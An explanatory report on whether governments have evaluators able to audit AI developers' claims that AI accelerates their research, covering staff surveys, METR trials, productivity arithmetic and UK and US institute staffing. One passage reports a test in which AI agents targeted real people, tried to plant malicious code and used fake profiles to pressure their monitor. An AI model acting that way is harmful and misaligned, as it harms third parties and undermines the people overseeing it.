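# Staffing government evaluators who can judge AI's effect on machine learning research productivity

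## What is an AI research speedup claim, and why would a government check one?

An AI research speedup claim is a statement that AI tools make a developer's research faster by some amount. It describes a change in research productivity, the progress a developer makes per unit of staff time and computing power. These claims come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models (the trained programs behind products like ChatGPT and Claude). In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research work their own models now do. A government that wants to know whether such figures are right needs evaluators who understand how frontier research works and can check developers' claims on the public's behalf.

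### What the researchers do, and where AI comes in

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. The researcher writes code to prepare the data, trains a small model on it and compares its scores with those of a model trained the usual way. The harder part is judging whether the gain is real and whether it will survive in a model many times larger. Each experiment takes time on expensive, scarce specialised chips, so researchers can't try everything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)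 describes the goal of much of this labour as getting one new improvement into a core model, and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

AI contributes to this research mainly through coding agents, programs that write, run and repair code for long stretches with little supervision. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of agent services a day at list prices, and the research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

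OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code dominated in January 2026. By August, help with technical problems and the monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's own measure, which found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves.

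### One claim in detail

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. It asked them how much they produced using Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models at the time, compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. According to Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that they "produced around 4x as much output" with the model.

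The company expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the question's exact meaning, and because earlier research had shown that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still found the overall claim plausible, and believes that a significant fraction of its technical staff now do their core work several times faster.

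So the 4x is the median of 130 guesses about a situation that none of the respondents was in. They know their own work better than anyone, so their guesses have some value, but they are weak evidence for a specific number. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It is also somewhat unclear what "output" covers. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, the raw difference in how long tasks take, and value, meaning what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. A researcher who finishes a low-priority chart in a tenth of the time is working much faster but adding little value.

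Anthropic has published other figures that look like rivals to the 4x:

| When | What Anthropic reported | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | About 4x output per researcher | Staff poll |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Code records |
| August 2026 | Research significantly faster, though by less than a factor of 2 | Risk report |

These can all be true at once. The company itself says the 8x almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, so METR (2026) built a small economic model to convert the 8x into a gain for the whole job. And researchers can produce four times as much while the models improve at well under four times the old pace, because experiments still have to wait for chips. The August figure, which Brinsa quotes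 in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), refers to that pace. Sometimes the developer gives no multiple at all. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, which accompanied two new versions of Claude, Anthropic wrote only that the model's ability to accelerate internal research was "in line with current trends". A few weeks later, the system card for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, included an estimate of at least 1.5x, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

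### Why a government would want to know

The plainest reason to check a speedup claim is that faster research leaves a government less time to prepare. If a developer's models improve twice as fast as before, a capability that officials expected in two years arrives in one, while laws, security patches and emergency plans take as long as ever. The speedup may also compound, since a better model can make the next round of research faster still. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The worry is common inside AI companies too. According to MINT Lab's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier"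 when it appeared in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, because they feared that capabilities would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, summarises a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers there expected rapid acceleration, while others saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The evidence since then has gone mostly against the second view, but the disagreement is still a reason to check. A government could do real economic damage for nothing if it restricted research because of a staff poll, or lose the time it had left to respond if it dismissed the poll.

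A government might also check speedup claims so that it can enforce rules on AI development. Several proposals would limit how fast capabilities grow or how far developers may automate their research. Bodkin and colleagues list some from 2026: a cap on the computing power a developer may spend on capabilities research, a compulsory delay before it may use a new model for AI research, and checkpoints tied to what models can do. To enforce limits on progress and automation, officials would need to measure how fast capabilities are growing and how much of the research AI does.

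Anthropic has written such a threshold into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. A small difference in an estimate could therefore determine whether the company judges that it has reached the threshold.

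On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a new risk report, which runs to 186 pages according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup at "not yet" a factor of 2. In a private version, Brinsa recounts, the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the speedup had already passed 2. METR's staff had access to the private version, and in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the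 threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought, based on the public evidence, that Anthropic had already met it.

Even a company acting in good faith has some reason to look fast when it is preparing to sell shares, and some reason to look slower when it is close to its own safety threshold. Outsiders cannot easily tell which incentive is stronger because details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

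### Who could check, and what they were built to do

Since 2023, governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it without legislation, and it has relied on developers agreeing to give it access to their models.

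Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and before that the US AI Safety Institute. It is a division of the Commerce Department, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. Two former officials described a recent request that the centre also report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026), *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The centre had no permanent leader at the time and had stopped publishing its research.

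The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their providers. It set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

All of these bodies developed around testing models. The evaluator receives a model, sets it tasks and scores what it does. The tasks might show whether it can find flaws in software or give useful help to someone building a biological weapon. Such tests can reveal alarming behaviour. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, described a cybersecurity test, disclosed by UK AISI in August 2026, in which agents running on the company's Mythos 5 model targeted real people and organisations. One agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles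 to pressure the person monitoring it.

A test like that can show that a model is good at programming, but not how much sooner a company with several thousand people and a fixed stock of chips will finish its next model because of it. Anthropic similarly says that public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, cannot measure the effect on AI development itself, and that measuring this effect requires evidence from inside the companies. Timing is also a problem because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Bodkin and colleagues note that requirements that begin at public release therefore miss the period when a model is already speeding up research.

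Auditing research productivity means examining the company that does the research. The fullest example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when the team included other companies' models. The assessment is much better evidence than a poll, but the range is wide,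 and readers cannot narrow it themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Existing standards for outside evaluators do not require this kind of access. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers access to a developer's systems, data and documentation. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

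Access alone would not settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to interpret it. In a simpler case, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The agents may have caused the rise, but the company's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, and someone has to judge how much each contributed. People learn to make that judgement mostly by running large experiments themselves, which few universities and hardly any government offices can afford. Developers also keep what they learn to themselves. Anthropic said its redactions protected confidential information that could accelerate its competitors. The people best able to judge a speedup claim therefore mostly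 work, or recently worked, for the companies that make such claims.

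## What must an evaluator know to judge such a claim?

Anthropic's fourfold figure could refer to any of four easily confused quantities: the time AI saves on a single task, the time it saves across a researcher's whole job, the increase in useful work the researcher produces, or the increase in the speed of research progress, meaning how quickly the company's models improve. The gain usually shrinks from each quantity to the next, and an evaluator needs different knowledge to judge each step. Someone who has never worked for a frontier developer can judge several of these steps well but would probably get others wrong.

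### From a faster task to faster research

This example uses invented numbers and is only an illustration. A research team spends 40% of its time on coding and 60% on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. AI agents then make the coding five times faster and change nothing else. Out of every 100 hours of work, the 40 hours of coding shrink to 8, so the same work now takes 68 hours and the whole job is 1.47 times faster:

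1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1.47

Even if the coding took no time at all, the job would be only 1.67 times faster, because the other 60 hours would remain.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5, so that both inputs matter equally. If the team does 1.47 times as much work with the same chips, it progresses 1.47^0.5 ≈ 1.21 times as fast. The team could truthfully claim that AI has made its coding five times as fast, or that AI has made its research 21% faster.

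To measure how much time AI saves on a task, an evaluator has to set up a fair comparison between people working with AI and people working without it. Statisticians and experimental economists do this for a living. They need a software engineer mainly to confirm that the finished code is equally good in both cases.

To estimate AI's effect on the whole job from its effect on one task, an evaluator needs a record of how researchers spend their time, which an economist can compile from calendars, logs and interviews. The arithmetic above assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but in practice it changes. If the mix had stayed the same, faster coding alone could explain Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code only if coding had previously taken up at least seven-eighths of the engineers' time. More likely, they now write much more code for each finding, or wordier code.

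METR converted the 8x into a gain for the whole job using formulas that allow for such a change. They assume that researchers can substitute code for other work to some extent, for instance by running ten variants of an experiment instead of debating which one to run. If coding took up half of the original job, the simplest formula gives a gain of 8^0.5 = 2.83. All the formulas METR tried gave more than 2, provided that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. With the numbers from the example, the simplest formula gives 5^0.4 = 1.90 instead of 1.47. Any economist knows both calculations, but to choose between them it helps to have watched researchers work with agents and to know whether the additional code really replaces other work.

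To judge how much of the additional output is useful, an evaluator must be able to read an experiment and say whether it was worth running. A university researcher in machine learning could often do this, at least for small experiments.

The exponents are harder to estimate. An economist would normally estimate them from past data, but a developer has only a few years of data, and its staff, chips and methods all improved together over those years. Someone who has run large experiments can narrow the range because they know how often a shortage of chips delays good ideas and how often a small experiment can stand in for a large one.

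The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Whole job | Progress | Who can check the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.47x | 1.21x | |
| Coding is 20% of the work | 1.19x | 1.09x | Economist with time records |
| Coding is 60% of the work | 1.92x | 1.39x | Economist with time records |
| Checking the AI's code takes 12 hours per 100 | 1.25x | 1.12x | Software engineer |
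| Half of the additional output is worthless | 1.24x (useful output) | 1.11x | Machine learning researcher |
| Exponents are 0.2 for labour, 0.8 for compute | 1.47x | 1.08x | Someone with experience of large experiments |
| Exponents are 0.8 for labour, 0.2 for compute | 1.47x | 1.36x | Someone with experience of large experiments |
| Computing power doubles as well | 1.47x | 1.71x | Anyone with the chip records |

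If Anthropic's staff really did four times as much useful work with the same computing power, then by the same equation, with an exponent of 0.5 on labour, progress would be 4^0.5 = 2 times as fast, which is the pace in the company's own safety threshold. With an exponent of 0.4 the result is 1.74, and with 0.6 it is 2.30. Two competent evaluators could therefore accept the poll at face value and still disagree about whether the company had reached the threshold.

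Experts have already disagreed over such a claim. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Using an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, Tadepalli found that accounting for these additional chips brings AI's share below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but training a finished model uses only part of a research team's compute.

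The objection is based on what a company would want to do, so records of how Anthropic actually divided its chips would do much to settle it. The dispute is also partly about what counts as an effect of AI. If the company bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably include the chips' contribution. An economist would quickly spot that ambiguity but would need help reading the chip records.

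### What METR's trials measured

Outsiders have studied the time saved on a task, the narrowest of these quantities, for longer than the others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on well-known open-source projects (software whose code is public) to which they regularly contributed. They described each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI on it, so they couldn't save the easy tasks for AI.

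Before tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, the developers forecast that using it would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they still believed it had made them faster. METR later said that they had overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

The 19% slowdown is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The gap between felt and measured speed remains more relevant, because experienced people working on code they knew well were wrong about whether AI was helping them at all.

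METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR called these results only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. In addition, developers who ran several agents at once could hardly say how long any one task had taken.

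All this probably pushed the measured speedup below the true one. A statistician would recognise the problem as a selection effect, meaning that the people and tasks in the sample differ from those left out, but METR learned how large the effect was by talking to the developers.

In late November 2026, METR piloted a design that avoids the refusals, described in its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants used AI on the same task, but METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a trained model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

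This is closer to frontier research than fixing open-source software, and nobody has to give up AI. But it compares one AI model with another. To learn how much faster people work with AI than without it, an evaluator would have to chain several such comparisons back to a time before AI tools, and the errors would compound. The pilot also used a single task with an obvious score, which much of research lacks.

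METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic instead measured progress itself, as the AI news site Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, this is about 29 points a year, up from 15.

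METR got a lower figure, 1.4x, when it included other companies' models, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated how good the frontier already was, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or near 3x.

By late 2026, evaluators have some measurements of single tasks and some of overall progress, but linking the two still depends mostly on judgement. METR described its 80% figure as a guess.

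### Surveys, code counts and benchmarks

Developers mostly support their claims with evidence that is easier to collect than trial results, such as staff surveys. Surveys can also address questions that no other method can, such as what a researcher would have worked on without AI. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed, while the three questions about the value of their work had medians between 1.4x and 2x. METR intended two of those three questions to be equivalent, but respondents answered them noticeably differently.

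METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR examined seven people who had given at least two answers of 10x or more. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. For surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends careful definitions and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people rating themselves.

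Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the Anthropic poll in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It wanted to know exactly what the question was, how long people had spent answering it, and what the company's leaders thought the acceleration was. An evaluator needs no frontier experience to ask these questions, and a good survey researcher would ask them before looking at the results.

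Counts of AI-written code come from records rather than memory, so they are hard to get wrong by accident, but they measure only volume. Redwood Research has suggested that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) rejects the amount of generated code as a measure of success, in favor of measures such as lead time (how long a change takes from start to delivery), the number of defects, and how easy the code is to maintain.

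Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined OpenAI's public repository for Codex, the company's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer working alone without AI would need to reproduce each change. By this measure, a small but growing share of contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This is a better measure than lines of code because padding inflates it less. However, it doesn't show whether anyone needed the changes, and a software engineer would want to check a sample of the models' estimates by hand.

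Benchmark scores measure what a model can do by itself on tasks with clear answers. They are easy to repeat and to compare across companies, but they can overstate a model's ability. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on some of the tasks from its first trial and found that the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. A newer agent would probably do better, but tests and reviewers still check for different things.

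A newer difficulty is that models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure reliably. METR's best-known benchmark measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent can complete half the time. By April 2026 the best agents had reached about 17 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

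### True figures that mislead

A company can mislead without falsifying anything, and often without meaning to. The simplest way is to report only the tasks that went well. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of METR's second trial by the blogger TFD (2026), shows how much this matters. The speedup was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected in advance to go much faster with AI, and 25% for the developer who gained most. A company could publish any of these figures honestly. A statistician would catch the problem by asking for the full list of tasks and when they were chosen.

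Counting work that nobody would have done without AI is harder to detect. Suppose a researcher cuts a planned analysis from ten hours to five, then spends one hour on an interactive dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. That is 30 hours' worth of work in six hours, a fivefold speedup. But without AI, the researcher would never have built the dashboard. If it is useless, the researcher has spent six hours to get ten hours' worth of results, and the speedup is only 1.67x. To avoid this problem, Anthropic polled staff about projects they would have worked on anyway, but METR suspects that people answering the company's surveys may still count the extra work in full. An economist would know to ask about such work, but only someone who understands the project can say whether the dashboard was useful.

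The figures can also leave out time spent on review, because a different person often does it, or it happens weeks later. A team may even look faster because it has stopped checking its code. Bodkin and colleagues studied more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and related projects. Between the start of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, including on code with no detectable AI involvement. Fewer comments don't prove worse code, and practice inside the companies may differ. A software engineer could test for the problem by following a sample of changes from the first draft to the bugs people later had to fix.

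Wording and baselines matter too. Anthropic's public statement that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2 was consistent with its private estimate. But Brinsa recounts that METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more. Any careful reader with access to the private report would have noticed this.

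Telling a single jump from a lasting change of pace seems to require the most specialised knowledge. Globaia describes an argument by three writers at Scheme that METR's data fit a one-time improvement as well as they fit AI steadily speeding up its own development. A single unusually large training run could have produced much of the jump, in which case the real speedup might be 1.2x to 1.5x. A statistician can see that both explanations fit the data, but to judge which is more likely, an evaluator would have to know what changed between one model and the next and how much improvement such a change normally brings.

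### Who can do which part

Outsiders can do more of this than the secrecy around frontier research might suggest.

| Part of the check | Main knowledge needed | Frontier experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design or criticise a staff survey | Survey methods | Not needed |
| Compare work with and without AI | Statistics, experimental design | Not needed |
| Work out how much of the job AI affects | Economics, time records | Not needed |
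| Check the quality of code and the time spent on review | Software engineering in large codebases | Helpful |
| Judge whether additional experiments were useful | Machine learning research | Helpful, and necessary for large experiments |
| Judge whether a small-scale gain survives in a large model | Large training runs | Necessary |
| Divide progress among AI help, chips and better methods | Economics and large training runs | Necessary |
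| Notice which records the developer has left out | How a developer runs its research | Necessary |

The experience in the last three rows also has to be fairly recent. OpenAI's agents took on new kinds of research work within the first eight months of 2026. A researcher who left a developer in 2024 would know a good deal about training large models but little about how people work there now.

Bodkin and colleagues give one of the more concrete accounts of what an expert evaluator might do inside a company. In an October 2026 paper, they propose "comprehension audits", which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it even though AI did much of the work. Their concern is safety rather than speed, because human approval means little if the people giving it don't know what they are approving.

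The auditors choose one contribution, such as a change to how the company trains its models. They read the code, the experimental results and the record of decisions, and then question the team for perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. They must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process they followed, and know the results well. They do not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the industry can. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure halts the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has corrected it.

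Under the proposal, auditors should have technical qualifications equivalent to those of subject-matter experts and go through the same kind of introduction as new technical staff. They may use AI to prepare, but must understand the material well enough to run the meeting themselves. This is because a well-prepared team can answer an auditor's obvious questions fluently, and only an auditor who understands those answers can think of a follow-up.

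Some of the design is ordinary statistics. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, auditors need to audit 22 chosen at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, or 45 if 5% would fail. A pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or around 1,000 hours between them, and the developer's staff around 150 hours, not counting the time to introduce the auditors and set up their access. The two auditors would grade separately at first, and the pilot would count as successful only if they agreed at least 90% of the time.

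Nobody has tried the method at a frontier developer yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. The method also wouldn't measure a speedup, but an evaluator could use the same kind of interview to test a speedup claim. The evaluator would pick a project at random and ask the team what it would have done without agents, which experiments changed a decision, and who checked the results. This would take longer than asking staff for a single multiplier, but it would give better evidence.

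Whether insiders are indispensable depends on how much weight one gives the last rows of the table. The argument that they are is that anyone can do the easy parts, but the answer a government wants depends on the hard ones, because the urgency depends on how fast progress is and how much of it comes from AI. In the illustrative example, changing only the exponents moved the result from 1.08x to 1.36x. Outsiders can't check the exponents independently, since developers don't publish what they learn from large training runs. They also depend on the company to tell them what they could examine. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR changed its mind several times about what might slow progress down, according to Globaia. Someone who had recently managed training runs would have started with a better idea of the likely bottlenecks, and would be harder for a confident company researcher to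 persuade.

Frontier experience, however, doesn't seem to make people good at measuring productivity. The developers in METR's first trial were experts in their own projects and still misjudged whether AI was helping. Anthropic rates how much of each research task AI does on a scale from 0 to 5, and when two staff members rated the same task, they gave the same answer only 35% of the time. Its researchers were also as unsure as METR's about what the redacted evidence meant. Hiring a few insiders won't settle the matter if they can't settle it with full access. Most of the known errors in speedup claims are familiar ones, such as selective samples and badly worded questions, which statisticians and economists know how to find.

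A mixed team can also get some of the knowledge it lacks by interviewing the developer's staff and bringing in specialists for particular questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends consortia and subcontracting when one auditing organisation lacks the necessary range of skills. The paper is about safety and security audits, but the same arrangement would suit a speedup audit. It also suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on the company's premises. A few people with frontier experience could then examine the training records while their colleagues handled the surveys, code and statistics.

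The case for the mixed team is stronger for most of the work. METR, an outside organisation, used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to produce an estimate far more useful than the poll. But a team with no recent insider would have to rely on the company's account of how much of the gain came from each of AI, chips and methods, which is the part the company has most reason to slant. One or two recent insiders might be enough for a single developer, if they had access to the records and worked with colleagues who would challenge their intuitions.

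Governments are recruiting for somewhat different work. The UK AI Security Institute advertised a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post, with a June 2026 deadline, in a team that studies whether tests of AI models remain reliable as the models become harder to understand. Research scientists need hands-on experience with large language models, the ability to find flaws in an argument, and "good research taste", which the institute explains as knowing what is important and avoiding dead ends. The institute also welcomes experience of frontier research and development. For engineers, experience with models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more is an advantage but not a requirement. The job may include reviewing developers' risk assessments, so some of these skills would apply directly to judging a speedup claim.

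The American centre, which advertised under its earlier name, CAISI, sets a broader test. Applicants for its Frontier Assessment team need a year of specialised experience, in AI research or building software, that shows technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering. A good software engineer could therefore qualify without having trained a model. The duties include running machine learning experiments and tracking indicators of AI progress. As in other federal computing jobs, applicants must also show attention to detail and customer service.

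Both advertisements suit bodies that test models. Neither requires experience with large training runs, and neither mentions economics, survey design or methods for separating one cause from another. A government that wanted to audit speedup claims would have to look for people with experience of large training runs as well as economists and statisticians, who would probably be much easier to find.

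## How many qualified evaluators do governments have, and how many would they need?

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, probably enough to form a team that could audit a claim about how much AI speeds up research. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. By a rough estimate, a government would need about 17 people to audit five frontier developers twice a year. That is not many for a government, but some of them would need recent experience of large training runs, and published headcounts don't show how many such people governments employ.

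### The British institute

DSIT (2026), the department that housed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in its accounts for the year to March 2026 that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI's website gives the same staff figure and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the full staff must be larger. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from May, gives a total of roughly 100 employees, but the official figures are more specific.

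Some of the institute's technical staff try to trick chatbots into giving out dangerous instructions, and others study cyberattacks, biological weapons or political persuasion. Most of them probably have no reason to know how a developer divides its chips among experiments. A few senior people do come from developers. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The published totals don't show how many of the technical staff have recently worked on large training runs. If one in ten had, the institute would have about ten people for the hardest parts of an audit, and if one in thirty had, it would have three or four.

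The institute receives £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The Star uses. That is nearly nine times CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million. The Star also mentions £360 million of government backing, which almost certainly covers several years because it is more than five years of funding at the current rate. Comparing it with CAISSI's one-year budget would therefore overstate the gap between British and American spending.

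The budget is also growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October, for testing, research and technical standards. If spread over four years, for example, that would add £30 million a year, raising the annual budget by nearly half. The £500 million from the same Budget given in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also pays for cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

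The institute's leadership has changed during the year. In May its interim director was Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) later announced a new role for the institute's chief technology officer, who also became security adviser to a government AI taskforce. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, whose names appear on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

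The new government also decided in July to disband DSIT and move its work to a larger business department. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. The institute's funding has risen since then, so the reorganisation doesn't seem to have hurt it financially. It is harder to tell whether researchers left because of it, since a headcount doesn't show how many people left and had to be replaced.

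### The American centre in 2026

CAISI has had a much worse year. In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over and resigned three months later. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary, and Axios reported that the department expected to announce a successor within weeks.

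It had not found one by early November. Arvind Raman has been running both the centre and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where he became director on 30 June. ABC News reports that other people have also left.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In March, NIST (2026) had presented its AI work to an advisory committee, and the slides listed reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, draft guidelines for evaluators and research on how AI agents cheat in tests. Publication matters even more for a speedup audit than for a safety test. Tadepalli could challenge METR's estimate for Anthropic only because METR had published it.

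CAISI formally reports to the NIST director, but it was recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but speedup estimates would be especially easy to manipulate. METR found at Anthropic that the result depends heavily on the method, so an official who wanted a particular answer could choose a method that produced it, without falsifying anything.

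In March, NIST asked its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, stated for each of the six teams that it "is not hiring at this time". That includes Frontier Assessment, the team whose job advertisement accepted good software engineers who had never trained a model. The one remaining route is through the Applied Systems team, which takes part in a research associateship programme with application rounds in February and August.

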